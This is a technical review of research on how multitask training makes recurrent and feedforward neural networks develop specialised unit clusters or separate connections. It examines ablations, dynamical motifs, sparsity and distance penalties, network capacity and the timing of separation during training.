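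The activation function had the largest effect on the number of clusters. More than 80 per cent of the networks with softplus or rectified linear units had more than five clusters, while about 80 per cent of those with tanh units, or with a tanh cut off at zero, had only two. The penalties that encourage sparse weights or sparse activity had much less effect, so clustering did not depend on them. However, no simple recurrent network with either version of tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the tanh figures come entirely from gated networks, which have extra learned weights that control how fast each unit changes.

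Saha and colleagues added an ablation test to their comparison of softplus and tanh networks. They silenced the units assigned to Anti by fractional task variance, then those assigned to a simple decision task, and scored how selectively each ablation damaged its own task rather than the other. Softplus networks scored 0.59 and tanh networks scored 0.00. In tanh networks, silencing the apparently specialised units harmed the other task about as much as their own. A better search for the right units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The test covered a single pair of tasks, chosen because they have no computation in common, so tanh networks failed at the unit level even in a case that favoured finding separation.

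Restricting how much the weights can change also weakens the clusters. The 2019 team trained networks on seven tasks in sequence, with a penalty for changing weights that had mattered for earlier tasks. Most units were similarly involved in both tasks that required ignoring a modality, and only small private groups remained. Networks that learned the tasks in the same order without the penalty still had large private groups, so the penalty, rather than the task order, seems to be responsible. Networks in which only some of the weights could change gave a similar result.

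A network can only build a separate group of units for a new task if it is free to rewire, and the penalty that protects old tasks takes away some of that freedom. This is why the penalty doesn't push new tasks onto fresh units, as might be expected. Recordings from monkeys performing a similar pair of tasks also showed mostly mixed units, so the clusters in the standard network may be a poor guide to how an adult brain learns a laboratory task.

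### Clusters that serve steps of a task

The 2019 ablations did not show why silencing one cluster should damage a whole family of tasks. To find out why, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied how a network's activity evolves over a trial. They used 15 of the 20 tasks because their simplified stimulus inputs could not represent the other five. During training, they mildly penalised large weights and high activity but did nothing to favour modules.

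Apart from noise, the input to these networks stays constant within each period of a trial, such as the stimulus, the memory delay or the response. For a constant input $u$, the network may have fixed points, which are states that it does not leave once it reaches them:

$$h^* = \phi(W h^* + W_{\text{in}} u + b^h)$$

The fixed points and the flow of activity around them determine what the network computes in that period. To remember an angle, for example, Driscoll and colleagues' networks learned an approximate ring of fixed points, where each position stands for one angle. Activity near the ring moves onto it but does not drift along it, so the network keeps the angle through the delay. The signal to respond then changes the input, which tilts the ring into a direction that the output weights can read. Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable pattern like this a dynamical motif.

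To find out whether two tasks share a motif, they blended the inputs for task A and task B:

$$u(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,u_A + \alpha\,u_B$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and located the fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and kept the same stability, they counted it as one motif that both tasks use. A sudden jump suggested two different motifs. As they point out, a smooth path shows that the motif is shared, but a jump is weaker evidence of separate motifs because a different sequence of inputs might still give a smooth path.

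One network was trained on two memory tasks, one requiring a response towards the remembered angle and the other a response away from it. The stimulus sent activity to a different place in each task, but both tasks then used the same ring. In the second task, the network reversed the angle before the memory period, so it stored the direction of its future response. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

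Driscoll and colleagues computed each unit's variance separately for every period of all 15 tasks. Units clustered by the kind of step they took part in. Several tasks that require memory of an angle shared one ring. Two tasks that require remembering only which half of the circle a stimulus fell in used a different memory, with one fixed point for each half. A few tasks, including two that require judging whether successive stimuli match, had steps so unlike the rest that no other task used them.

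Ablation supported this interpretation. Silencing the cluster associated with delayed responses damaged only the tasks that include a delayed response. In those tasks, the fixed points and the network's activity barely changed during the stimulus period. The network failed later, when the ring no longer tilted towards the output. Silencing the cluster for reversed stimuli left the fixed points of the ordinary memory task almost unchanged but altered those of its reversed version.

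The damage extended across several tasks but was confined to one step in each, as separation by sub-computation predicts. If each cluster belonged to a task, silencing it would damage that one task throughout the trial. However, the clusters match the motifs less closely than the labels suggest. The boundaries between clusters depend on an arbitrary cut-off, and for the two kinds of memory Driscoll and colleagues had to silence two adjacent clusters together.

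They also found the same groups of related task periods in tanh networks, but as patterns across many units instead of as separate sets of units. They link cleanly separated sets to activation functions that cannot go negative. The 2019 results only partly fit this, because most networks with a tanh cut off at zero, which also cannot go negative, had the minimum number of clusters. The two studies may disagree because one counted clusters and the other counted near-zero entries in the units' profiles.

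### The same clusters without connections between units

The clusters do not show that training divided the recurrent connections into a module for each cluster. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) trained a network whose only recurrent connections ran from each unit to itself. It learned all 20 tasks as well as a fully connected network did, and the task variance analysis still found 12 specialised clusters.

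The units of such a network send no signals to each other, so its clusters cannot reflect modules in the wiring between them. Khona and colleagues traced the clusters to the input weights from the task cues to the recurrent units. These weights had become similar for tasks from the same family, and this similarity alone formed blocks that matched the families.

A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a rectified unit has a self-connection of zero and receives a stimulus spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the cue for a task adds 0, the unit's activity equals the stimulus and has a variance of 1/12. If the cue adds −1, the unit is silent and its variance is zero. If 50 such units have a cue weight of 0 for all the Go tasks and −1 for all the decision tasks, they will form a perfect "Go cluster", and silencing them could well ruin the Go tasks, even though the units don't interact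 with each other.

The network can solve the tasks because they demand so little of its recurrent connections. Leaving out the activation function, a unit with self-connection $w$ and input $b_t$ follows

$$h_{t+1} = w h_t + b_t$$

If a unit's self-connection weight $w$ is close to 0, the unit tracks its current input. If $w$ is 1, it adds up all the input it has received, without decay. For values in between, its memory fades over about $-1/\ln w$ steps, which is roughly 1.4 steps for $w = 0.5$ and 100 steps for $w = 0.99$. In the trained network, most self-connections were near 0 or 1. Ablating the units with weights near 0 did not hurt performance, but ablating those with weights near 1 reduced it to chance on every task except two that require an immediate response and so need no memory. Khona and colleagues then fixed every self-connection at 1 and trained only the other weights, and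 the network still learned all 20 tasks.

The 20-task set mostly requires a network to hold inputs and add them together. A network can even distinguish Go from Anti tasks by adding a different cue vector to the same stimulus vector before applying the output weights.

So the fact that units cluster by task variance doesn't show that the recurrent connections form modules. Driscoll and colleagues' comparison with untrained networks doesn't show this either. They found that trained networks were more similar to one another in how they grouped the task periods than untrained networks were to trained ones, so learning must have produced the grouping. But the cue weights are also learned, and they were enough to produce clusters in the self-connected network.

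The ablation results still hold, since silencing a cluster damages some tasks and spares others, whatever caused the units to specialise. Khona and colleagues also did not show that fully connected networks solve the tasks in the same way. In the 2019 network, the private groups did inhibit each other through recurrent connections, and Driscoll and colleagues observed memories and responses in networks that were free to use all their connections. The control shows that a network *can* produce the clusters without any such wiring, so the clusters alone are not evidence for it. Liu and colleagues also warn that groups defined mainly by correlations in the input could disappear when those correlations change.

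### A harder set of tasks

Tasks that a network can solve without connections between its units are a poor test of how training organises those connections. Khona and colleagues therefore built a harder collection, Mod-Cog, by extending the original tasks in two ways.

The first extension applies to the 12 of the 20 tasks that include a delay. The length of the delay varies, and the network must shift its response around the circle by an amount that depends on that length. The shift can go clockwise or anticlockwise, which gives 24 new tasks. The second extension applies to all 20 tasks and replaces a single response with a moving one, which starts at the usual angle and drifts steadily around the circle in one of the two directions. This gives 40 more tasks. Together with the originals there are 84, and combining the two extensions adds another 48, for a total of 132.

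In both cases the network has to keep changing what it holds in memory, whereas before it only had to preserve it. Networks of self-connected units stayed below 50 per cent accuracy on the 84 tasks, even with about six times as many units as the original set required. Each task still has its own cue, so the input does not indicate which tasks share steps.

Clusters also formed in networks trained on the 84 tasks. A fully connected network of 2,500 units formed 33, and a network of the same size restricted to local connections formed 24. Clustering is therefore not confined to tasks that are too easy. But these results do not show that the connections separated, because Khona and colleagues again identified the clusters by task variance, the measure they had just criticised. A network that needs connections between its units to solve the tasks may still use the same connections for every task.

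### Two additions in one LSTM

The most direct evidence on connections comes from a simpler problem and predates the self-connection control. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores, forgets and passes on. The network received four two-digit numbers and had to add the first pair and the second pair separately, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input units, and each answer had its own output units. Because both pairs required the same operation, the network could have learned addition once and used the same connections for both sums.

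Csordás and colleagues trained a mask for each sum on the frozen weights and found that the two masks had few weights in common. Since nobody knows how much overlap to expect, they relied more on how accuracy changed when they removed the weights in a mask. The table shows the average accuracy for the version in which the LSTM saw both pairs at once. Guessing would give 1 per cent.

| Weights left in the network | First sum | Second sum |
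|---|---|---|
| Only the mask for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except that mask | 2% | 100% |
| Hidden part without that mask; input and output weights for both sums kept | 16% | 97% |

The last row gives the best evidence about recurrent connections. The two sums have different input and output units, so some of their weights must be separate, and removing those would be enough to produce the result in the second row. In the last row, the network keeps the input and output weights it needs for both sums, yet the loss is still highly selective. The first sum therefore depends on a set of connections within the hidden part of the network that the second sum hardly depends on.

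The separation was less clean when the LSTM handled the pairs in turn. Removing the second sum's hidden weights cut accuracy on that sum to 42 per cent, but also reduced accuracy on the first to 76 per cent. Because these networks have redundancy, calling connections a task's "own" does not mean that only those connections could perform it.

A second experiment reversed the conditions. The network now had to add or multiply the same two numbers, with an extra input specifying the operation, and the answer always appeared on the same output units. Addition and multiplication differ far more than two additions do, so a network that organised its connections by type of computation should have separated them more. In the LSTM, removing the weights for addition reduced accuracy to 2 per cent on addition and 6 per cent on multiplication. Removing the weights for multiplication also destroyed performance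 on both. The hidden weights overlapped less than the input and output weights, so there was some specialisation, but neither operation worked without the weights that the other used.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. The experiments changed both factors at once, so they cannot measure the effect of each. But the two factors should have had opposite effects on sharing, and both times the result was the one expected from the location of the inputs and outputs. They suggest that to reuse one adder, the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers into a common format, send them through the same connections and then direct each answer to the right place, and that learning a second adder may be easier.

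Driscoll and colleagues' networks did reuse a memory across tasks, which seems to contradict this result. The location of the inputs and outputs may explain the difference. Their networks use the same output units for all tasks, and can receive the stimuli for most of the tasks that share a memory through the same inputs. The 2019 clusters are also consistent with this explanation. Decisions about the two modalities are the same operation on different input units, and the network developed a separate cluster for each, followed by a common group close to the shared output. This explanation is an inference across very different networks, and varying only the location of the inputs on the 20-task set would test it better.

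### From units to connections

Evidence about units can sometimes show that a task does not use certain connections, because a silent unit's outgoing connections cannot affect the task in progress. In the 2019 network, each task's private group was nearly silent during the other task, so the two tasks used largely different connections out of those groups, although they shared the connections within the common group. This separation is real, but it may be only a by-product of cue weights that switch units off.

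Most clusters do not support even this inference, because a unit with no task variance is not necessarily silent. A researcher would have to check the unit's activity or ablate the connections before drawing conclusions about them. None of the 20-task studies described here trained masks for the tasks or removed recurrent connections one at a time, so they give no usage or overlap ratios to compare with chance.

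There is also some reason to doubt that multitask training alone will divide the wiring. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) studies artificial neural networks in general. Networks trained on modular tasks settled on non-modular solutions when their units had no noise, or had noise that did not depend on their activity. The 2019 networks also had noise that did not depend on activity, yet they still formed clusters of units, which is one more sign that units can specialise without the wiring becoming modular.

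There is strong evidence that ordinary training on many tasks regularly produces specialised groups of units, provided that the activation function is suitable and the weights are free to change. These groups tend to serve steps that several tasks share. The LSTM result shows that training can also separate the recurrent connections used by two tasks without an explicit instruction to do so. However, this happened with two copies of the same operation, and two different operations did not separate cleanly.

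## How does the separation change as training goes on?

Any separation between tasks develops during training, as the network goes from random weights to specialised units. It might increase steadily until training stops, appear early and level off, or peak and then decline. To find out which, researchers have to save copies of the network during training and measure the separation in each one. Few have done this, and the clearest results for individual connections come from networks that are not recurrent.

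### Five rules in a feedforward network

Shi and colleagues trained feedforward networks with three hidden layers of 300 units. Each network took two seven-bit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and had to compute the last seven bits of $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. It gave all five answers at once, each on its own output units, so it needed no task cue. Training lasted 5,000 epochs (passes through the training examples), and they saved each network every 1,000 epochs. They trained 30 networks at each of four sparsity penalty strengths, $l = 0$, 1, 5 and 10.

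For every saved copy of the network, the researchers used derivatives to estimate how important each weight was for each rule. They again selected the top quarter and computed the score $M$, which is higher when each selected weight matters mostly for one rule.

Without a penalty, $M$ rose only modestly, to a final median of 0.28 for the weights into the first hidden layer, 0.38 for the second and 0.28 for the third. With $l = 1$, the second and third layers reached 0.44 and 0.48. With $l = 5$, $M$ for the third layer rose from 0.52 at epoch 1,000 to 0.88 at epoch 5,000, and with $l = 10$ it rose from 0.73 to 0.87. Doubling the penalty therefore made the rules separate sooner but not further. Under these stronger penalties, the second layer levelled off at intermediate values and the first stayed only weakly specialised.

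So separation grew progressively, but mostly in the deepest layer and under a sparsity penalty. The early part of the curve is missing because training had already updated the weights about 5,000 times by the first checkpoint, with 2,500 training examples in batches of 512. At the strongest penalty, much of the separation may have formed before then.

These scores also need a chance level, as overlap does. Suppose each of the five rules selects a random fraction $p$ of the weights, and all selected weights are equally important. Many weights will belong to only one rule by luck, and the expected score is

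$$M_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-(1-p)^5-p}{4p}$$

For $p = 0.25$ this gives 0.51. The networks without a penalty ended well below that, so their rules shared more of their important weights than chance predicts. (Unequal importances would only raise the chance level.)

The penalised networks are harder to judge because the penalty reduces the number of weights each rule uses. At $p = 0.05$ the formula gives 0.88, which matches the final value for $l = 5$. However, most weights in these sparse networks are close to zero and cannot matter for any rule. If the random draws are limited to weights that matter for at least one of the five rules, $p$ must average at least 0.2, and the chance level is then 0.59 or less. By this fairer standard the deepest layer probably did separate the rules, although very unequal importances could still raise the chance level. Shuffling the importance scores at each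 checkpoint would show how much of the rise came from rules using different weights and how much from each rule using fewer weights.

Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers keep features that several rules need, while later layers contain features that are easier to assign to one rule, but their mathematical argument covers only a linear approximation of the network. The output layout may also contribute, because if the penalty removes a third-layer unit's output weights to every rule but one, all the weights into that unit serve only that rule.

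### Which penalties produce separation

At the end of training, the weights selected for each rule also worked better on their own in the penalised networks. With $l = 1$, each set was about as large as without a penalty, but it preserved its rule much better. With $l = 5$, the sets were far smaller, and accuracy stayed close to that of the full network. Raising $l$ to 10 did not increase $M$ further.

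Shi and colleagues also compared three forms of penalty at $l = 5$. Each charges a weight $w$ in proportion to $|w|^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ equal to 0.5, 1 or 2. Training pushes the weight towards zero with a strength proportional to the derivative,

$$\frac{d}{d|w|}\,|w|^\gamma = \gamma\,|w|^{\gamma-1}$$

For a weight of 0.01, this is 5 when $\gamma = 0.5$, 1 when $\gamma = 1$, and 0.02 when $\gamma = 2$. The squared penalty almost stops acting on small weights, so it leaves many of them slightly above zero. In the experiment, it produced much larger sets of weights for each rule, and these sets preserved their rules less well. $M$ in the deeper layers was also lower than with the other two penalties.

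This supports the idea that removing connections, rather than only shrinking them, helps to separate the rules. But the penalties can differ in strength at the same $l$. For a weight of 0.05, the squared penalty is 20 times smaller than the penalty with $\gamma = 1$, which may explain some of the difference. A better comparison would tune each penalty until the networks were equally accurate. It would also follow the networks throughout training, since this comparison covers only the end.

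The depth result has no direct counterpart in a simple recurrent network, which uses the same connections for early and late processing. Researchers have to measure directly whether tasks come to use more separate connections during training.

### A thousand tasks in sequence

The longest record for a recurrent network comes from *IP2-RSNN* (Yu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which used a spiking network, whose units communicate through brief pulses instead of continuous values. The researchers gave each of the 256 units adjustable properties, such as how quickly it forgets its input and how much input it needs to fire. They then trained the network on 1,000 tasks from the same family, one after another, and counted the training iterations each task required. They were studying learning to learn, or progressively faster learning across a series of similar tasks.

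The experiments used four families of tasks. In the two "choice" families, the network had to choose the correct one of two labels for a stimulus after a delay, and each new task used new random stimuli. One of these families also had a context signal that could reverse the labels. In the two "repeat" families, the network had to reproduce the stimulus after the delay or, on some trials, hold its output near zero.

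In the choice families, modularity rose unevenly at first and then gradually declined. The number of groups fell, and units' group membership became more stable. Yu and colleagues think the network first forms distinct modules and later weakens the boundaries between them to integrate information. In the repeat families, modularity fell, the number of groups rose and membership became less stable. Yu and colleagues attribute these changes to the need to spread detailed memories over several groups.

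These results contradict a general rule that modularity keeps growing with experience. They are less informative about separation between tasks, because the modularity score is computed from correlations between units' activity, even though the analysis is described as structural in the appendix. The score therefore doesn't show which connections changed, or how the connections necessary for task 10 compare with those necessary for task 900.

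A difference in model settings, rather than the kind of task, could have caused the different trends in choice and repeat tasks. Yu and colleagues made the rate at which a unit's internal voltage decays adjustable in both repeat families but fixed it in both choice families. They also report that an ordinary recurrent network did not show the same dependence on task type.

To see how modularity related to learning speed, the researchers ranked the 1,000 tasks by modularity and split them at the median. In the choice families, the network learned the more modular half in fewer iterations than the less modular half, but in the repeat families it needed more.

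A shared trend could produce this link without any causal connection. In the repeat families, both modularity and the number of iterations fell over the sequence. The less modular half would therefore contain mostly late tasks, which the network learned faster because it had more experience. The same reasoning predicts the direction of the link for the number of groups and the stability of membership, in both kinds of family. In the choice families, modularity rose and then fell, but slow early tasks with low modularity could still produce the reported link. Comparing tasks that are close together in the sequence would remove most of this effect. Without that comparison, the result is weak evidence that modularity speeds up or slows down learning.

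### Activity and wiring on different schedules

A network's activity can become modular faster than its connections do. Tomoda and colleagues measured both in their recurrent networks, which they penalised for carrying the same information in both halves. In the two-bit memory task, the modularity of activity rose quickly within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, while the modularity of the recurrent weights rose more gradually. Activity in the two halves also came to match different memory bits before the input and output weights had fully specialised.

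This time course covers only the 10 of 20 runs that later developed clear wiring modules, so it cannot show how often activity separates without the wiring separating afterwards. The signal-separation experiment showed the same order when averaged over all 20 runs. Tomoda and colleagues conclude that functional specialisation comes before structural reorganisation and probably drives it.

The order is clear in their measurements, but the causal claim is less secure. Training can only specialise activity by changing some weights, so some of the wiring must change before or while activity specialises. The delay may come partly from $Q$, which depends on relative differences in connection strength. With two equal groups, average strengths of 1.1 within groups and 0.9 between them give a $Q$ of only 0.05, though this small difference may already affect activity. If each average includes 0.8 left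 over from the random starting weights, and this gradually disappears, the averages fall to 0.3 and 0.1 and $Q$ rises to 0.25, even though the difference between them is the same.

The experiments with a penalty on weight size fit this explanation. In the signal-separation task, adding the penalty raised the average score for the weights from 0.013 to 0.088 but barely changed the score for activity. The penalty may therefore have made an existing division visible in the weights by removing connections the network didn't need. It could also have strengthened the division, and $Q$ alone isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

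The order in which activity and wiring separate may also depend on what the training rewards. Tomoda and colleagues penalised shared information in the units' activity, which directly encouraged the activity to separate. Liu and colleagues penalised long connections, which acts directly on the wiring, and report that functional and anatomical clustering "emerge together".

### When training weakens the groups

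A network can also start with modular wiring and lose it. Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this loss in spiking networks that learned from rewards. Each action had its own group of units, and the groups competed through their spikes to choose the action. At the start, the networks had half of the possible connections within groups but only 5 per cent of those between groups.

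Some of the networks used a learning rule that favoured connections within groups. The table shows averages over 20 runs per task for the networks trained without this rule. In CartPole, the network balances a pole on a moving cart; in Acrobot, it swings up a two-part arm; and in LunarLander, it lands a small spacecraft.

| Task | Mean weight between groups | Connections per unit within its group | Share of weight within groups |
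|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.094 → 0.001 | 9.5 → 9.5 | 0.91 → 1.00 |
| Acrobot | 0.084 → 0.187 | 9.5 → 6.9 | 0.83 → 0.62 |
| LunarLander | 0.048 → 0.140 | 15.6 → 4.5 | 0.77 → 0.31 |

In CartPole, the connections between groups practically vanished within about the first 200 of 400 training episodes. In Acrobot their mean weight more than doubled, and in LunarLander it almost tripled. The LunarLander networks also lost most of their connections within groups, mainly between episodes 2,500 and 5,500 of 10,000.

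The learning rule keeps each unit's total outgoing weight near 1, so when connections within a group weaken, connections to other groups tend to grow. Links between groups can therefore strengthen even if the task does not require more communication between them. Ramavarapu and colleagues have not established why the connections within groups decayed in LunarLander. They suggest that a training penalty on firing rates, the rule for total weight or the much longer training could be responsible.

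They describe the final LunarLander network as "less modular than chance", but they compare it with starting wiring that already favoured the groups. With four groups of 32 units and equal weights between all pairs, about 24 per cent of the weight would fall within groups, slightly less than the final network's 31 per cent. Losing modularity also did not obviously hurt performance, since LunarLander networks did about as well with or without enforced modularity.

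Each network in this experiment learned one task, and its groups stood for actions within that task. The results show that training can strengthen or weaken modular wiring, but they cannot show whether two tasks move onto separate connections or back onto shared ones. Even if a network learned several tasks, a change in its wiring would not establish that the tasks had become more or less separate, because modules can be only weakly specialised, as Béna and Goodman found.

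### What is missing for recurrent connections

None of the studies described here tracks, over the course of training, how much each of several tasks depends on each recurrent connection. Ramavarapu and colleagues followed the recurrent weights during training, but in networks that learned only one task. Tomoda and colleagues' experiment used two memory bits, which come closer to two tasks, but the modularity score for the weights does not show which bit a connection serves. The evidence from the 20-task set comes from networks that had already been trained, and it mostly concerns units rather than connections.

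Some evidence suggests that training history affects modularity. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several tasks, or learned incrementally, than when they learned a single task. This comparison does not show how the separation changes during training. The claim that tasks gradually move onto separate recurrent connections is therefore inferred from evidence about feedforward connections, recurrent activity, and wiring in networks trained on one task.

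Researchers could test this directly by saving copies of a recurrent network frequently during training, finding the connections each task uses in every copy, and comparing their overlap with chance. Early measurements could mislead, because a network that cannot yet do a task has no set of connections sufficient for it. If the network learns Go long before a decision task, a low overlap between them might only mean that it has not finished learning the decision task. Comparing pairs of tasks once the network has reached the same accuracy on both would avoid this problem, and continuing to train and measure after that would show whether the separation lasts.

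## What pushes tasks onto separate connections?

Training adjusts the weights to reduce error, plus any penalty the experimenter adds. Nothing in ordinary training directly rewards separation, so if tasks end up on different connections, that arrangement must have had a lower error, had a smaller penalty, or been easier to reach. The most obvious reason for separation is that two tasks may require different values of the same weight.

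### Two tasks that need opposite weights

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and multiplies its input, which is always +1 or −1, by that weight. In task A the output should equal the input. In task B it should be the opposite, as in a miniature version of Go and Anti. The squared errors are

$$L_A = (w-1)^2, \qquad L_B = (w+1)^2$$

The sum of the two losses is $2w^2 + 2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$. There, the network outputs zero for every input, and the loss on each task is 1. Training stops at this point because the derivatives of the two losses are −2 and +2, which cancel.

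If the network instead has two weights, and the task cue switches on $w_A$ in task A and $w_B$ in task B, the total loss becomes $(w_A-1)^2 + (w_B+1)^2$. Training moves the weights to 1 and −1, and both losses fall to zero. More generally, if the tasks need weights $a$ and $b$, the best shared weight is halfway between them and leaves each task a loss of $(a-b)^2/4$, so separate weights bring no improvement when $a = b$.

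This example assumes a spare weight and a working switch, whereas an ordinary recurrent network has to learn to silence the right units. It also assumes that the output can be reversed only by reversing a weight. As Khona and colleagues pointed out, a different cue vector can be enough to tell Go from Anti, so these two tasks may conflict less than you would expect from their descriptions.

The example also assumes that each weight is used in only one task. Suppose instead that $w_1$ is active in both tasks and the cue adds a second weight, $w_2$, in task B. The losses are then $(w_1-1)^2$ and $(w_1+w_2+1)^2$, and both are zero when $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -2$. Task B depends on task A's connection as well as its own. So conflict explains why a second connection helps, but not why the tasks would use entirely separate connections.

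A penalty on the size of the weights can determine whether two tasks share a weight or use separate ones. Leaving aside the cue's own weights, the absolute values add up to 2 when each task has its own weight and to 3 when task B corrects task A's, so the penalty favours separation here. If both tasks needed a weight of 1, the total would be 1 with a shared weight and 2 with separate weights, so the same penalty would favour sharing. This may partly explain why a sparsity penalty made the rules more separate in Shi and colleagues' feedforward networks, although those networks had no cue and gave each rule its own outputs.

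In the one-weight network, making one task more important moves the compromise without giving that task a connection of its own. If errors on task A count five times as much, $w$ settles at 2/3, with a loss of 0.11 on task A and 2.78 on task B. Shi and colleagues multiplied the loss for one of their five arithmetic rules by five. Emphasising $a^2$ or $b^2$ improved that rule and made the others worse on average, as a shared weight would. But emphasising $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ improved all five rules, and emphasising $a+b$ made even $a+b$ worse.

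They then kept only the weights selected for one rule and compared accuracy on that rule with average accuracy on the other four. The gap was 0.16 to 0.19 in the networks where every rule had improved, and much smaller in those where one rule had improved while others got worse. The trade-offs therefore appeared where the rules were less separate. This fits the conflict account, although the experiment does not show whether sharing weights caused the trade-offs.

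### More tasks than a small network can learn

Wu and Gu trained simple recurrent networks on different numbers of tasks from the 20-task set and found that wiring modularity rose when units were scarce. If separation required spare weights, a shortage of units should instead force tasks to share. Each batch of trials came from one randomly chosen task, and they computed the modularity index $Q$ from the recurrent weights at regular intervals.

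In networks of 64 or 32 units, $Q$ showed no clear relationship with the number of tasks. In networks of 25 or 16 units, it rose with the number of tasks. The change was clearest in networks trained on only three tasks, whose $Q$ was mixed in with the others' at 64 units but well below it at 16 units. Wu and Gu conclude that limited capacity makes networks develop modules to handle many tasks, perhaps because modules let them reuse a small number of circuits.

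The small networks also performed worse, and Wu and Gu describe those with 25 and 16 units as struggling to support multitask learning. Their high $Q$ might therefore reflect an efficient solution or a failure to find one. If every connection has the same strength, no grouping of the units scores above zero. If a few weights are much larger than the others, an algorithm that searches for the best grouping can put the units they connect together and find a positive score. A small network that keeps making errors on 20 tasks may well develop such uneven weights, whether or not they help. Comparing networks of the same size, as Wu and Gu did, removes the effect of size on $Q$ but not the effect of uneven weights. Shuffling each network's weights and repeating the search would show how much of the rise remains, as would comparing only networks that had reached the same accuracy.

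The other difficulty is that $Q$ measures how the wiring divides, not which tasks use which module, and the tasks may divide differently or not at all. If Wu and Gu are right that small networks reuse their circuits, adding tasks would both make the wiring more modular and increase the overlap between tasks. Their result is therefore compatible with the idea that a shortage of units forces sharing.

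### Tasks and connections that arrive gradually

Wu, Gu and seven colleagues later compared recurrent networks trained on one cognitive task, on several at once, and on several introduced incrementally. In *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2026), they report that multitask training increased modularity most when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity, in line with the 2024 result. Incremental training produced the most modular networks.

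Because the researchers chose the training schedule, the difference in modularity can be attributed to it. It is less clear which feature of the schedule matters. Shi and colleagues summarise the same work as linking modularity to task demands, capacity and the way connections grow, so the order of the tasks, the growth of the network, or both could be responsible.

Wu and Gu (2024) tested whether adding connections gradually makes a network more modular. They started with 84 units and no recurrent connections, then added 10 connections every 500 batches until there were 800, about 11 per cent of all possible connections. Other networks of the same size had all 800 from the beginning. They placed the connections in three ways: at random, with a preference for short distances (using distances from human cortical data), or by a mixture of the two. Averaged over 10 runs, the growing networks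 became more modular than the fixed ones with all three methods. The growing networks' performance also varied more with their modularity.

At that rate, growth takes 40,000 batches, so training time ranges from the whole run for the first connections added to almost none for the last. The growing networks therefore differ from the fixed ones in how long each connection trains, and probably in how uneven the final weights are, which can itself raise $Q$. A useful control would be a fixed network in which each connection stays frozen until its turn to start training.

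A new connection also doesn't automatically become dedicated to a new task. In the earlier two-weight network, $w_1$ is always on and the cue adds $w_2$ in task B. Suppose training on task A has set $w_1$ to 1, and $w_2$ then becomes available with a value of 0. If training continues on task B alone, both weights have the same derivative, so they fall together, to 0 and −1. This eliminates task B's error but raises task A's loss to 1. If trials of both tasks alternate, the weights go to 1 and −2, and both tasks work. Adding a connection makes it possible to separate the tasks, but something still has to protect task A's weight while the new one develops.

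The 2026 study also removed selected connections and found that the incrementally trained networks kept their performance advantage, which suggests that the removed connections contributed little. Modularity need not be the explanation, because any network that concentrates its weight in a few strong connections will still perform well without the weak ones. A useful test would again compare networks with equally uneven weights but different degrees of modularity.

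The task-trained networks resembled biological brain networks more closely than did networks shaped only by spatial constraints. The similarity was clearest in connection lengths and in the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a unit are also connected to each other. The study presents this as a causal explanation of how functional demands shape the brain's wiring. The training experiments support a causal claim about artificial networks, but the resemblance only makes the same cause plausible in brains, where long development, growth rules and limited energy could produce similar statistics. Two networks can also have similar clustering coefficients, or similar values of $Q$, even if tasks use their connections differently.

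### A cost on long connections

Brains also have to fit their connections into a limited space. Liu and colleagues imitated this with brain-inspired modular training, the method behind the spatial clusters described earlier. They placed 400 recurrent units on a 20-by-20 grid and minimised

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \left( \|W\|_1 + \|W_{\text{in}}\|_1 + \|W_{\text{out}}\|_1 + \|b^h\|_1 + \|b^o\|_1 + A\,\|D \odot W\|_1 \right)$$

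Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the error on the tasks, and each pair of double bars means the sum of the absolute values inside. $D$ holds the distances between units, and $\odot$ multiplies each recurrent weight by the distance it spans. Setting $A$ to zero leaves a plain sparsity penalty, and setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the penalty. In the main experiment, $\lambda$ was $10^{-5}$ and $A$ was 1.

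If the grid is scaled to fit a square of side 1, neighbouring units are 0.05 apart and units in opposite corners are 1.9 apart, adding horizontal and vertical distance. The penalty per unit of weight is therefore 1.05 for a connection between neighbours and 2.9 for a connection between opposite corners. When either would work equally well, training will tend to keep the shorter one.

Gradient descent can shrink connections but cannot move units. If a unit works closely with a group on the far side of the grid, its long connections remain because shrinking them would hurt performance. The algorithm therefore swaps the positions of two units, along with all their connections, whenever doing so lowers the penalty on long connections. Swapping doesn't change what the network computes.

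After training on the 20-task set, only about 100 of the 400 units still contributed appreciably to any task, and most of them lay near the middle of the grid. Connection strength fell quickly with distance, apart from a second, smaller peak at a distance of about 0.6, which Liu and colleagues attribute to connections between modules. To check that the clusters were local, they counted the units with no neighbour from the same functional cluster and measured the area each cluster covered. Both measures fell well outside the range from 10,000 random rearrangements of the units. The result also held for the harder 84-task set.

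In the main experiment, the distance cost gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than a plain sparsity penalty, but the two methods were about equal when the researchers arranged the units along a line or used the 84 tasks. Part of the advantage in the main experiment is unsurprising because one of the two measures of sparsity was total wire length, which only the distance cost is designed to reduce. The other measure, the number of active units, is a fairer test.

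Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how related units come to lie together. It is unclear whether the distance penalty also changes which connections each task uses, because they identified the clusters by task variance and compared positions. The plain sparsity penalty may have produced a similar division, with the units scattered over the grid. A simple test would be to train a network with the plain penalty, then swap its units' positions to shorten the wiring, without further training. If the same clusters appeared, the distance penalty would mainly have changed where the units lie within an existing division.

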